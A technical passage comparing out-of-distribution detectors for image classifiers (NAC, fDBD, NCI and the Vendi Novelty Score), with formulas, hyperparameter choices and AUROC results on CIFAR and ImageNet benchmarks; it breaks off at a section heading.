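$O^*$ is therefore the number of training images that a bin needs for full coverage. Suppose $O^* = 50$ and a layer has four neurons. For a test image, their states fall into bins that hold 120, 50, 10 and 0 training images. The coverages are 1, 1, 0.2 and 0, and the layer's score is their average, 0.55.

The cap prevents a few very common states from offsetting several rare ones. Without it, an image with counts of 180, 10, 5 and 5 would have an average $O/O^*$ of 1.0, the same as an image with four counts of 50. With the cap, the first image scores 0.35 and the second still scores 1.0.

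The final score is the sum of the layer averages:

$$S_{\mathrm{NAC}}(x) = \sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{N_\ell}\sum_{n=1}^{N_\ell}\Phi_{\ell,n}(\hat z_{\ell,n})$$

where $N_\ell$ is the number of neurons in layer $\ell$. If a second layer scored 0.80, the total for the example would be 1.35.

This detector's full name is NAC-UE, where UE stands for uncertainty estimation. The same paper also proposes NAC-ME, which measures how much of each neuron's range the training data cover and uses the result to choose between trained models.

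### Output, influence and prediction work together

Liu and colleagues tested each of the three factors in the neuron state on ImageNet, using the last block of a ResNet-50. The OOD images came from the far-OOD sets iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

| Factors in the neuron state | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Output $z$ | 89.42 |
| Influence on the logits, $\partial f/\partial z$ | 64.13 |
| Prediction, $p-u$ | 80.96 |
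| Output and influence | 88.90 |
| Influence and prediction | 87.85 |
| Output and prediction | 89.47 |
| All three | 94.57 |

Combining a neuron's output with its influence gives a slightly lower AUROC than output alone, so the figures do not quite support the NAC paper's conclusion that any combination improves on a single factor. Adding the network's prediction to the output raises AUROC by only 0.05 points, but adding both the prediction and the influence raises it by 5.15 points. The truck example would suggest this, because telling whether a neuron supports the predicted class requires knowing both its influence and the prediction.

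The paper also reports FPR95, but it is unclear which definition the figures follow. The text defines FPR95 as the error rate on OOD images, while the baseline figures come from OpenOOD, which measures the error rate on in-distribution images.

### Which layers help

A ResNet has four main blocks, from layer1, nearest the input, to layer4, just before the penultimate feature. Liu and colleagues started with layer4 and added the earlier blocks one by one. The AUROC percentages are averages over far-OOD sets:

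| Layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer4 | 93.21 | 58.37 | 94.57 |
| layer4 and layer3 | 94.35 | 85.25 | 95.05 |
| layer4 to layer2 | 94.46 | 86.94 | 95.23 |
| All four | 94.60 | 86.98 | 95.29 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, NAC scores almost as well with layer4 alone as with all four blocks. Adding the other three raises the score by 1.39 and 0.72 points, respectively. Liu and colleagues conclude that a single layer already performs well. On CIFAR-100, however, layer4 alone is only a little better than chance, and nearly all the improvement from adding the other blocks comes from layer3.

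Results on individual datasets suggest that the earlier layers help NAC detect digits more than scenes. Using all four blocks of the CIFAR-100 network, NAC reached an AUROC of 93.15% on handwritten digits and 92.40% on house numbers, but only 73.05% on the scenes of Places365. Early layers respond strongly to low-level appearance, which distinguishes digits from ordinary photographs more clearly than it distinguishes scenes. MDSEns, the Mahalanobis detector that combines several layers, shows a more extreme version of this pattern, with CIFAR-100 AUROCs of 98.21% for handwritten digits and 42.27% for Places365.

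Liu and colleagues suggest a different explanation for the weak Places365 result, which is that neurons behave less consistently in a less accurate network. Their CIFAR-100 network classified only 77.25% of ID images correctly, compared with 95.06% for the CIFAR-10 network. Both explanations could be true, but low accuracy alone doesn't explain why the same network did so well on digits.

Giving the layers different weights, chosen by random search, raised the CIFAR-10 average further, from 94.60% to 95.80%. Liu and colleagues observe that larger weights on deeper layers often work better, but the best combination they found gave layer3 a weight of 0.8 and the deeper layer4 only 0.4.

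### Twelve settings for a four-layer detector

Each layer needs a number of bins $M$, a steepness $\alpha$ and a full-coverage count $O^*$, which makes 12 settings for four layers, besides the choice of layers. Liu and colleagues chose the following values on OpenOOD's validation images, which include some OOD images:

| Layer | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 ($M$, $\alpha$, $O^*$) | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 ($M$, $\alpha$, $O^*$) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 ($M$, $\alpha$, $O^*$) |
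|---|---|---|---|
| layer4 | 50, 100, 50 | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 3,000, 10 |
| layer3 | 500, 1,000, 100 | 1,000, 10, 500 | 50, 300, 500 |
| layer2 | 50, 0.001, 5 | 50, 1, 500 | 500, 0.01, 50 |
| layer1 | 500, 0.001, 100 | 50, 0.005, 5 | 1,000, 1, 5,000 |

The hyperparameter search covered three values of $M$, six of $O^*$ and five or six of $\alpha$, which gives 90 or 108 combinations for each layer. Testing every combination across four layers would take more than 65 million runs.

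The steepness $\alpha$ matters most. With layer4 alone on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 85.48% at $\alpha = 1$ to 92.11% at 10 and 93.21% at 100, then fell to 86.00% at 500 and 54.69% at 1,000, which is little better than chance.

For example, suppose two images give the truck neuron products of 0.009 and 0.018, and the histogram has 50 equal bins. With $\alpha = 1$, the states are 0.502 and 0.504, which fall into the same bin. With $\alpha = 100$, they are 0.71 and 0.86, several bins apart. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, both are above 0.999 and fall into the last bin. The histogram can separate the two images only if the steepness suits the typical size of the products.

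The size of the products depends on the network. The penultimate feature averages each map of layer4, so each position receives a fraction of the gradient. ResNet-18 has 16 positions per map on CIFAR-10, while ResNet-50 has 49 on ImageNet, so its products are smaller. This probably explains part of the increase in the best layer4 steepness from 100 to 3,000.

NAC is less sensitive to the other two settings. On the same CIFAR-10 test, the AUROC stayed between 90.38% and 93.21% as $r$ varied from 0.1 to 50. It was highest at $r = 1$, which is the density of a neuron whose states are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 10 to 1,000 bins, the AUROC ranged from 89.69% to 93.21%, and 50 bins worked best. Too few bins make the estimated distribution coarse, while too many leave only a few images in each bin.

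Some of the chosen values give the settings effects that their names don't suggest. The ImageNet detector used 1,000 training images for ResNet-50, but layer1 had an $O^*$ of 5,000. No bin can hold more than 1,000 images, so coverage in that layer can never exceed 0.2, and $O^*$ in effect reduces the layer's weight in the sum. On CIFAR-10, layer2 had a steepness of 0.001. If the 50 bins are equally wide, a product must exceed 80 in size to leave the two bins around 0.5, so this layer probably captures little more than the sign of each product.

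The paper describes bins on a logarithmic scale, and pytorch-ood makes its bins narrower towards 0 and 1. By default, pytorch-ood uses $M = 50$, $\alpha = 100$ and $O^* = 50$ for every layer. The paper used these values for layer4 of the CIFAR-10 network but very different ones for other layers and for ImageNet, so NAC will probably need tuning on a new network.

### Why about 1,000 training images can be enough

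Liu and colleagues built their histograms from 1,000 training images for each ResNet, which is 2% of CIFAR-10's training set and about 0.1% of ImageNet's. For a ViT-B/16, they used 50,000 images.

A small sample can work because each histogram describes only one number, whereas KNN estimates density over all 512 features jointly. With 1,000 images and 50 bins, the average bin holds 20 images. A bin that should hold 5% of the images will contain about 50, give or take 7. Such sampling errors also partly average out over the 960 neurons in the four blocks of ResNet-18.

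Liu and colleagues found that 1% of the CIFAR training data worked about as well as all of it. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, found that using more data could make NAC worse. They changed only the number of training images and measured the average AUROC over OpenOOD's six CIFAR-10 test sets:

| Share of training images | Number of images | NAC's average AUROC |
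|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 89.29 |
| 1% | 500 | 93.09 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 93.37 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 89.74 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 87.05 |

The likely cause is that $O^*$ is an absolute count. Suppose a state occurs in one of every 1,000 training images. With 1,000 images and $O^* = 50$, its coverage is about 0.02. With 50,000 images, its bin holds about 50, so the state counts as fully covered. Nearly every state then looks familiar, and the score can no longer separate images. Raising $O^*$ in proportion to the sample, here to 2,500, should prevent this. If Liu and colleagues retuned $O^*$ for each sample size, that would explain why they saw no decline.

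On CIFAR-100, the effect was small. The AUROC was 80.97% with 1% of the images, 81.72% with 10% and 80.80% with all of them, compared with 83.36% in the main experiment.

### Later tests

Canevaro and colleagues ran NAC with its usual settings and got almost the same CIFAR results as the original paper. On CIFAR-10, NAC's AUROC was 90.93% for near-OOD data (90.88% in the original paper) and 94.60% for far-OOD data (also 94.60% in the original). On CIFAR-100, it was 87.07% for far-OOD data but only 75.94% for near-OOD data, which the original experiments did not include.

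NAC was also tested on the full-spectrum version of OpenOOD's ImageNet test, whose ID images include corrupted photographs, drawings and other unusual versions of known classes that a detector should still accept. Its AUROC was 87.48% for far-OOD images and 59.48% for near-OOD images. Other detectors also scored low on the near-OOD images, including KNN at 51.82%. NAC may react to a change of style even when the object belongs to a known class, but this test does not show that the problem is specific to NAC.

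Rozumnyi and colleagues ran NAC on their 655 mislabelled ImageNet photographs. With a ResNet-50, its AUROC was 55.0%, close to both chance and KNN's 54.1%. With seven stronger backbones, its AUROC ranged from 67.5% to 79.2%.

NAC did better there by FPR95, which here is the share of OOD images accepted. With the transformer SwinV2-B, it accepted 73.3%, the lowest share of any of the 21 detectors, although its AUROC was only 67.5%. Relative Mahalanobis++ accepted slightly more, 75.6%, but had an AUROC of 77.9%. Many of the OOD images that NAC accepts must therefore score well above the threshold, among the most familiar-looking ID images, so raising the threshold slightly would not reject them.

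*Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (Franke, Förster and colleagues, 2026) adapts NAC to regression, where a network predicts numbers instead of classes. Regression has no class probabilities to compare with a uniform vector, so the researchers replaced the KL divergence with the Mahalanobis distance between the prediction and the average prediction on familiar data. They trained small networks on ten tabular datasets and made OOD examples by shifting each value by about four standard deviations.

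Franke and colleagues compared NAC with an ensemble of ten networks and with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly while randomly switching off neurons. NAC's scores correlated most strongly with the OOD labels on six of the ten datasets. The test was fairly easy because the shift was large and they tuned NAC on OOD examples made in the same way as the test examples.

On familiar data, NAC's scores had the weakest correlation with the size of the network's errors of the three methods on seven datasets. The researchers who made this comparison see this as an advantage for a detector that should respond only to OOD inputs. It means, however, that a high NAC score is little assurance that a prediction on a familiar input is accurate.

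### What is lost by treating neurons separately

NAC keeps a separate histogram for each neuron, so it does not record which states occur together. Suppose two neurons both support the class "cat", one responding to faces seen from the front and the other to faces seen from the side. Each is often active in training, but the two are never active in the same image. If an unfamiliar image activates both and the network predicts "cat", each neuron has full coverage and NAC does not flag the image. KNN could detect it, because no stored feature has both values at once.

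Canevaro and colleagues illustrate the problem with training points arranged in an L shape on a plane. A point in the empty area inside the L can have familiar horizontal and vertical coordinates, so a detector that checks each coordinate separately accepts it.

NAC partly makes up for this by including the network's prediction in each neuron's state. All neurons share the same $p - u$, so a neuron that normally responds to trucks enters an unusual state when the network predicts a cat. Conflicts between evidence for different classes therefore affect the score even though each neuron has its own histogram. Unusual combinations within a class, like the two views of a cat's face, can still go undetected.

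Canevaro and colleagues' own detector divides the training data into groups, so that simple descriptions of individual features fit each group better. For each group, it trains a small Kolmogorov–Arnold network on features from several layers of the frozen classifier. In these networks, every input passes through its own learned curves, and training changes a curve only near values that occur in the data. The detector compares the trained and untrained curves at the feature values of a new image. A large difference means that similar values occurred in training. An image counts as in-distribution if its features match at least one group.

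With all the CIFAR-10 training data in a single group, this detector had an average AUROC of 46.08%, worse than chance. With five groups it reached 90.39%, and with ten, 94.12%, slightly above NAC's 93.37%. Grouping is clearly essential to that design, but not necessarily to every detector with separate features, since NAC with neuron outputs alone still reached 89.42% on ImageNet.

*NERO* (2025) considers neurons jointly. It measures how much each neuron contributes to the prediction, groups these contribution patterns by class, and scores a new image by the distance from its pattern to the class centres. An unusual combination of contributions can increase this distance even if each contribution is common on its own. However, the detector again relies on distances to a few class centres, and one centre may represent a class with several distinct patterns poorly.

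## fDBD, NCI and the Vendi Novelty Score, which avoid the search

fDBD, NCI and the Vendi Novelty Score are later detectors that reduce the training data to a few vectors, such as the overall mean feature or one main direction per class, and combine these with the classifier's weights or probabilities. They don't compare each input with thousands of stored features, as KNN does, or run a backward pass for every image, as NAC does.

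### fDBD measures the distance to decision boundaries

A classifier divides its feature space into regions, one for each class. The further a feature lies from the boundaries of its region, the more it has to change before the prediction switches. Liu and Qin (2023) introduced fDBD in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*. They reasoned that a network's predictions should be more decisive for familiar images, so ID features should lie further from the boundaries than OOD features.

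Let $\hat y$ be the predicted class and $c$ any other class. The exact distance to class $c$ is the smallest change to the feature that makes the network predict $c$. After this change, $c$ must have a higher logit than every other class, and finding the nearest such point generally takes an iterative search. fDBD simplifies the problem by requiring only that $c$ overtakes $\hat y$. The points where these two classes tie form a hyperplane, and the distance to it is

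$$d_c(x) = \frac{f_{\hat y}(x) - f_c(x)}{\|w_{\hat y} - w_c\|_2}$$

where $w_c$ is the column of $W$ that belongs to class $c$. The numerator is the difference between two logits that the network has already computed. Ignoring the other classes can only make the target easier to reach, so $d_c$ is never larger than the exact distance. For the nearest boundary the two are equal. Liu and Qin measured a relative error of less than 1.5%.

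They also found that features further from the training mean $\mu_0$ tend to be further from the boundaries, whether they are ID or OOD. The score therefore divides by the distance from the mean and averages over all the classes that the network did not predict:

$$S_{\mathrm{fDBD}}(x) = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c \ne \hat y} \frac{d_c(x)}{\|h(x) - \mu_0\|_2}$$

Suppose three classes have the weights (3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4), with no biases and a training mean at the origin. The feature (5, 0) has logits of 15, 0 and 0 and is 3 units from both boundaries. The feature (5, 3) has logits of 15, 12 and −12 and is 0.6 units from one boundary and 5.4 from the other, so its average distance is also 3. But (5, 3) is 5.83 units from the mean, while (5, 0) is 5 units away. Dividing the average by this distance gives a score of 0.51 for (5, 3) and 0.60 for (5, 0).

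The division makes fDBD mostly a measure of direction. If all classes have the same logit at $\mu_0$, each term in the sum is the cosine of the angle between $h - \mu_0$ and $w_{\hat y} - w_c$. The division also makes the score sensitive to changes that don't affect the logits. A shift in the null space of the last layer leaves every $d_c$ unchanged, but the score falls if the shift moves the feature away from the mean.

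On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the average boundary distance alone had a mean AUROC of 86.5% over four OOD sets, and the distance from the mean alone was close to chance at 51.8%. Their ratio reached 89.26%. The largest gain was on Textures, from 86.79% to 92.12%.

fDBD stores only the training mean and the distances between pairs of weight vectors, and it has no settings to tune. Its main assumption is that the network is less decisive about unfamiliar images once distance from the mean is taken into account. Liu and Qin prove a version of this for Gaussian classes with equal spread $\sigma$ in every direction and evenly spaced means. They define the ID region as all points within $2\sigma$ of a class mean. In 512 dimensions, however, samples from such a Gaussian typically lie about 23$\sigma$ from their mean, so almost none would fall inside that region. The proof illustrates the idea, but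 the case for fDBD rests on experiments.

### Independent tests of fDBD

In the original CIFAR-10 comparison on four far-OOD sets, the average AUROC was 94.20% for fDBD, 94.15% for KNN and 94.05% for ViM. The gap was wider on ImageNet, with 89.26% for fDBD, 85.93% for ViM and 85.01% for KNN, although KNN was better on Textures.

Two studies from 2025 included fDBD as a baseline for new detectors of their own. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, ran it on OpenOOD's ResNet-18 networks. Rakotoarivony (2025), in *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a DenseNet, a BiT and a ViT. Their average AUROC percentages, mostly on far-OOD data, were:

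| Network and training data | MSP | ViM | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90.68 | 93.36 | 93.16 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 79.32 | 81.65 | 81.95 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.17 | 96.58 | 96.14 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 75.62 | 90.95 | 90.73 |
| BiT, ImageNet | 82.19 | 89.87 | 89.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 88.62 | 93.68 | 92.92 |

fDBD and ViM are within a percentage point of each other in every row, so the large lead over ViM in the original ImageNet test did not carry over to these networks. KNN was also level with fDBD on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Its four results average 93.07%, although the paper prints 89.24%, apparently by mistake.

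*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* ranked fDBD second, behind its own method, on the CIFAR benchmarks with a DenseNet and a WideResNet. The paper argues that fDBD needs the training classes to be well separated in feature space.

Published averages for fDBD on the six OpenOOD test sets for CIFAR-10 differ. *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023), a second paper by the two researchers who proposed fDBD, gives 89.36%, while Pasarkar and Dieng give 92.30%. The higher figure is more credible because Stoica and colleagues' results on Textures and Places365 match Pasarkar and Dieng's to two decimal places. Some implementations make the scaling by distance from the mean optional, which might account for the difference.

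Stoica and colleagues replace the formula for $d_c$ with the distance to a counterfactual, a nearby feature that the network assigns to another class. On CIFAR-100, this raised the average AUROC from 81.95% to 97.05%. Greater precision is unlikely to explain such a large gain if fDBD's estimate is already within 1.5% of the exact distance. Their method finds counterfactuals with a nearest-neighbour search, so it probably measures something other than the distance to the boundary. It also requires the search that fDBD avoids.

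### Neural collapse and the NCI detector

Neural collapse sets in when training continues after the classifier has stopped making mistakes on its training images. Its full definition has four parts:

1. The features of each class shrink towards their class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread out at equal angles. The cosine between any two approaches $-1/(C-1)$, which gives an angle of 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.
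3. Each centred class mean lines up with the weight vector of its class.
4. The classifier's answer becomes the class with the nearest mean.

Liu and Qin combine the first and third parts to show that a training feature minus the overall mean approaches a multiple of its class's weight vector. The weight vectors can therefore replace the stored features that KNN searches. An unfamiliar image was not used in training, so its feature is less likely to align with any of the weight vectors.

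Their detector, NCI (neural collapse inspired), measures this alignment with

$$\mathrm{pScore}(x) = \frac{w_{\hat y}^\top (h(x)-\mu_0)}{\|h(x)-\mu_0\|_2}$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the centred feature and the predicted class's weight vector, multiplied by the length of that weight vector. In the three-class example, (5, 0) has a pScore of 3 and (5, 3) has a pScore of 2.57, so NCI ranks them in the same order as fDBD.

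The pScore ignores the length of the centred feature. Liu and Qin argue that evenly spread class means need room, which should push ID features away from the origin. They therefore add the sum of the feature's absolute values:

$$S_{\mathrm{NCI}}(x) = \mathrm{pScore}(x) + \alpha \|h(x)\|_1$$

NCI stores only the training mean and the constant $\alpha$, because the classifier already contains the weight vectors. Liu and Qin choose $\alpha$ from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1, using images of random noise as stand-ins for OOD data.

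### Backbones that have not collapsed

Networks in ordinary use rarely collapse completely. Liu and Qin argue that a partial trend is enough, and they observed it early in training. By epoch 50, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 already separated SVHN images with an AUROC of 94.44%, compared with 91.27% for MSP. Their results on finished networks show where feature length has to make up for weak clustering. The figures are average AUROC percentages on OpenOOD's test sets:

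| Network and training data | KNN | pScore alone | NCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.18 | 90.47 | 90.46 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.55 | 84.41 | 88.56 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 91.44 | 93.26 | 93.64 |
| Swin v2, ImageNet | 75.88 | 78.87 | 80.97 |

On CIFAR-10, the features cluster strongly and the length term adds nothing. The term adds more than 4 points on the ImageNet ResNet-50, whose features cluster less strongly. Adding the same term to KNN on that network raised its AUROC from 82.43% to 86.37%, so the benefit is not specific to neural collapse. The term helps only when ID features are longer than OOD features, which Müller and Hein found is not generally true.

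Pasarkar and Dieng argue that NCI can do worse on classifiers that have not collapsed. In their tests on a ViT-B/16, its AUROC was 82.72%, only slightly above MSP's 81.03%. The two papers must have used differently trained ViTs, because SCALE, a detector that rescales features before computing the energy score, had an AUROC of 94.09% in one and 68.58% in the other. Even so, NCI's success on one ViT-B/16 did not carry over to the other.

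Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured the mismatch between centred class means and weight vectors, where zero means perfect alignment. The mismatch was 0.03–0.13 for the convolutional network VGG-13 and 0.85–1.27 for fine-tuned ViTs. fDBD was often among the best detectors on VGG-13 when the OOD images were moderately or very different from the training data. On the ViTs, scores based on residuals or reconstruction errors usually did better.

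Within convolutional networks, their model for choosing detectors tended to select fDBD and NCI when class means and weights were less well aligned, the opposite of what NCI's derivation suggests. This correlation comes from a limited set of networks, but it suggests that NCI's accuracy doesn't depend only on how closely a network approaches full collapse.

### The Vendi Novelty Score measures added diversity

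Pasarkar and Dieng's Vendi Novelty Score (VNS) measures how much adding an input's feature to a class's training features would increase their diversity. A leopard may add more diversity to a collection of cats than a typical cat, which adds little.

The underlying measure of diversity is the Vendi Score. For $N$ features of length 1, the similarity matrix $K$ has the entries $K_{ij} = h_i^\top h_j / N$. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are never negative and add up to 1, so they can be treated like probabilities. The Vendi Score is the exponential of their entropy, and VNS uses the order-2 version:

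$$\mathrm{VS}_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}$$

The result is an effective number of different items. Two identical features have a score of 1, two at right angles have a score of 2, and two 60 degrees apart have a score of 1.6.

$K$ has a row for every training image, but the much smaller matrix $\rho_c = X_c^\top X_c/N_c$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues. Here, the rows of $X_c$ are the $N_c$ normalised features of class $c$. If $h$ is the normalised feature of a new image, adding it to the class gives

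$$\rho_c' = \frac{N_c\,\rho_c + h h^\top}{N_c+1}$$

and the novelty of the image for that class is

$$\Delta_c(x) = \log \mathrm{VS}_2(\rho_c') - \log \mathrm{VS}_2(\rho_c)$$

One image changes the diversity of a large class very little, so the detector multiplies $\Delta_c$ by $N_c$. Expanding the logarithms for large $N_c$ gives

$$N_c \Delta_c(x) \approx 2 - 2\,\frac{h^\top \rho_c h}{\mathrm{Tr}(\rho_c^2)}$$

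The numerator of the fraction is the average squared cosine similarity between the new feature and the class's training features. The denominator is the same average over all pairs of those training features. Novelty is therefore positive when the new image is less similar to the class's training images than they are to each other.

Pasarkar and Dieng simplify this further by keeping only the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_c$ of each $\rho_c$ and its eigenvector $u_c$. This is the rank-one approximation:

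$$N_c \Delta_c(x) \approx 2 - \frac{2\,(u_c^\top h)^2}{\lambda_c}$$

If $\lambda_c = 0.8$, a feature whose cosine similarity to $u_c$ is 0.95 has a novelty of −0.26, and one whose cosine similarity is 0.6 has a novelty of 1.10. For CIFAR-10, the detector stores ten such directions of 512 numbers each, while KNN stores 50,000 features.

The last step combines the classes. Let $T_K(x)$ be the $K$ classes with the highest softmax probabilities. The class-based part of the score is

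$$S_{\mathrm{local}}(x) = \sum_{c \in T_K(x)} N_c\, p_c(x)^\gamma\, \Delta_c(x)$$

A small $\gamma$ gives unlikely classes considerable weight. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a class with a probability of 0.1% has a weight of 0.50, and one with a probability of 90% has 0.99. The weights do not have to add up to 1, so spreading the same probability over more classes increases their total. This usually raises the score of an image the classifier is uncertain about, because most of the unlikely classes contribute positive novelty.

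An optional correction subtracts a similar novelty score computed from all training features together, much as relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a distance computed from all the training data. A higher final score means an image is more likely to be OOD, whereas a higher fDBD or NCI score means it is less likely.

The rank-one version of VNS assumes that one direction describes each class well, although Pasarkar and Dieng present VNS as free of restrictive assumptions about the distribution of features. Their measurements on three ImageNet networks support this assumption, since the largest eigenvalue was on average about ten times the next. Keeping 50 directions per class instead of one raised the AUROC by at most 0.11 points.

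### Accuracy of the Vendi Novelty Score

The comparison below gives Pasarkar and Dieng's AUROC percentages, averaged over six OpenOOD test sets for each CIFAR dataset and five for ImageNet. RMDS++ is relative Mahalanobis distance with normalised features.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
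| MSP | 89.83 | 78.60 | 81.55 | 81.03 | 82.48 |
| KNN | 92.19 | 81.66 | 78.89 | 78.89 | 79.57 |
| RMDS++ | 91.44 | 81.62 | 85.27 | 88.07 | 87.16 |
| fDBD | 92.30 | 80.48 | 85.26 | 82.90 | 82.96 |
| NCI | 90.43 | 81.56 | 88.38 | 82.72 | 83.85 |
| VNS | 93.13 | 82.29 | 89.27 | 87.48 | 88.79 |

With CIFAR-10 as the training data, VNS had the highest AUROC of the 12 detectors on every test set. It led KNN by 0.24 points on CIFAR-100 images and by 1.76 points on house numbers. When the training data was CIFAR-100, it had the highest average AUROC but led on only one of the six test sets.

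VNS averaged 88.51% over the three ImageNet networks, compared with 86.83% for RMDS++, and it adds far less computing time. RMDS++ did better than VNS on the ViT. SCALE and its successor AdaScale did better than VNS on the ResNet-50, reaching 90.46% and 92.12%, but both fell well behind VNS on the two transformers.

KNN's five individual ImageNet results are identical for the ResNet-50 and the ViT, almost certainly because someone copied one set by mistake. KNN's published ImageNet average of 79.12% includes the duplicated results. In OpenOOD's own figures, KNN averages 82.55% on the ResNet-50, which is still below VNS.

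Much of VNS's lead on ImageNet seems to come from the probability weighting. Without it, VNS fell from 89.26% to 84.98% on the ResNet-50. When Pasarkar and Dieng added the same weighting to RMDS++, its average over the three networks rose from 86.83% to 88.33%, almost level with VNS. Measuring diversity instead of Mahalanobis distance therefore makes little difference to accuracy on ImageNet, but it requires much less computation.

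On CIFAR-10, however, only the predicted class is used, because the paper tries values of $K$ up to a tenth of the number of classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. The weighted RMDS++ scored 91.21%, slightly below the ordinary version, so the weighting cannot explain why VNS does better there.

### One per cent of the data, and tuning on noise

VNS also works with very few training images. With 1% of ImageNet, or about 13 images per class, its average AUROC was 88.96%, compared with 88.59% for the full training set, a difference smaller than the reported variation of about 0.7 points. A single main direction per class is easy to estimate from a small sample, and the softmax probabilities do not depend on the sample. KNN's AUROC also changed little in Liu and Qin's ImageNet comparison, falling from 85.01% to 84.59% when the bank shrank to 1% and $k$ shrank with it.

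The detector has three settings, which are $K$, $\gamma$ and whether to apply the global correction. Pasarkar and Dieng chose them by separating training images from synthetic noise, with each pixel drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. Unlike OpenOOD's tuning procedure, this needs no real OOD images.

Noise looks nothing like a photograph of an unfamiliar animal, and Pasarkar and Dieng acknowledge that settings chosen with it may not suit the inputs a system meets in use. Choosing settings this way worked well in their ImageNet tests. When they fixed one setting at a time and retuned the others, no alternative beat the original choice by more than 0.15 points. Some were clearly worse, such as $\gamma = 1$, which lowered the ResNet-50 result from 89.26% to 87.45%.

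## Which detector scores highest, on CIFAR-10 and elsewhere

Of the three main detectors, NAC has the highest AUROC on CIFAR-10. KNN is close behind on near-OOD images, and ViM is second on far-OOD images. The order changes on larger datasets and other networks, and a detector near the top of one table can score below plain softmax confidence in another.

### CIFAR-10 with OpenOOD's ResNet-18

The table gives AUROC percentages as the mean and standard deviation over three trained networks. The NAC figures come from Liu and colleagues, who introduced NAC and followed the OpenOOD protocol. The other figures come from Zhang and colleagues.

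| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 90.73 ± 0.43 |
| Energy | 87.58 ± 0.46 | 91.21 ± 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis (MDS) | 84.20 ± 2.40 | 89.72 ± 1.36 |
| Relative Mahalanobis (RMDS) | 89.80 ± 0.28 | 92.20 ± 0.21 |
| ViM | 88.68 ± 0.28 | 93.48 ± 0.24 |
| KNN | 90.64 ± 0.20 | 92.96 ± 0.14 |
| NAC | 90.88 ± 0.25 | 94.60 ± 0.50 |

On near-OOD images, NAC leads KNN by 0.24 points, which is about one standard deviation. Three networks are too few to establish such a small difference. Comparing them on each network separately would be a better test, because a network that suits one detector may also suit the other, but the published averages don't allow this. NAC's lead is clearer on FPR95, at 30.80% against 34.01% for KNN, although the two figures may not use the same definition.

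NAC leads more convincingly on far-OOD images, by 1.64 points over KNN and 1.12 over ViM. ViM beats KNN by 0.52 points on far-OOD images but trails it by 1.96 on near-OOD images.

All these differences are small in practice. On near-OOD images, NAC correctly ranks about 91 of every 100 pairs of one ID and one OOD image, and MSP ranks 88.

The newer Vendi Novelty Score (VNS) is also close to NAC. Pasarkar and Dieng reported that it averaged 93.13% over the six CIFAR-10 test sets, and NAC's results average 93.36%.

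NAC has the best result in the table of post-hoc detectors, but methods that change how the network is trained can score higher on the benchmark. In Zhang and colleagues' results, LogitNorm, which holds the length of the logit vector constant during training, reached 92.33% near-OOD and 96.74% far-OOD. Outlier exposure, which also trains on images from outside the known classes, reached 94.82% and 96.00%.

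### Digits and textures account for most of NAC's lead

The averages hide a clear pattern in the individual test sets:

| Detector | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | MNIST | SVHN | Textures | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.19 | 88.87 | 92.63 | 91.46 | 89.89 | 88.92 |
| Energy | 86.36 | 88.80 | 94.32 | 91.79 | 89.47 | 89.25 |
| MDS | 83.59 | 84.81 | 90.10 | 91.18 | 92.69 | 84.90 |
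| RMDS | 88.83 | 90.76 | 93.22 | 91.84 | 92.23 | 91.51 |
| ViM | 87.75 | 89.62 | 94.76 | 94.50 | 95.15 | 89.49 |
| KNN | 89.73 | 91.56 | 94.26 | 92.67 | 93.16 | 91.77 |
| NAC | 89.78 | 91.98 | 94.86 | 96.05 | 95.64 | 91.85 |

NAC scores highest in every column, but it is nearly tied with KNN on CIFAR-100 (objects) and Places365 (scenes). About 90% of its total far-OOD advantage over KNN comes from its leads of 3.38 points on SVHN (house numbers) and 2.48 on textures. ViM also beats KNN by almost 2 points on each of those two datasets, but trails it by about 2 points on CIFAR-100 and Places365.

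NAC's use of earlier layers explains much of its lead. When Liu and colleagues restricted NAC to the network's last block, its far-OOD average fell to 93.21%, only 0.25 points above KNN and slightly below ViM. They reported only averages for that experiment, so it doesn't show directly that the earlier layers help most with digits and textures. A related experiment suggests that they do help with digits. Giving each layer its own weight raised the AUROC on SVHN from 96.05% to 98.10%, but on Places365 only from 91.85% to 92.31%.

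ViM probably does well on the same images because of its residual, and Kamoi and Kobayashi's SVHN experiment with low-variance directions supports this explanation. A proper test would measure the average residual for each of the six test sets on OpenOOD's networks.

### NAC's lead does not extend to every CIFAR-100 test

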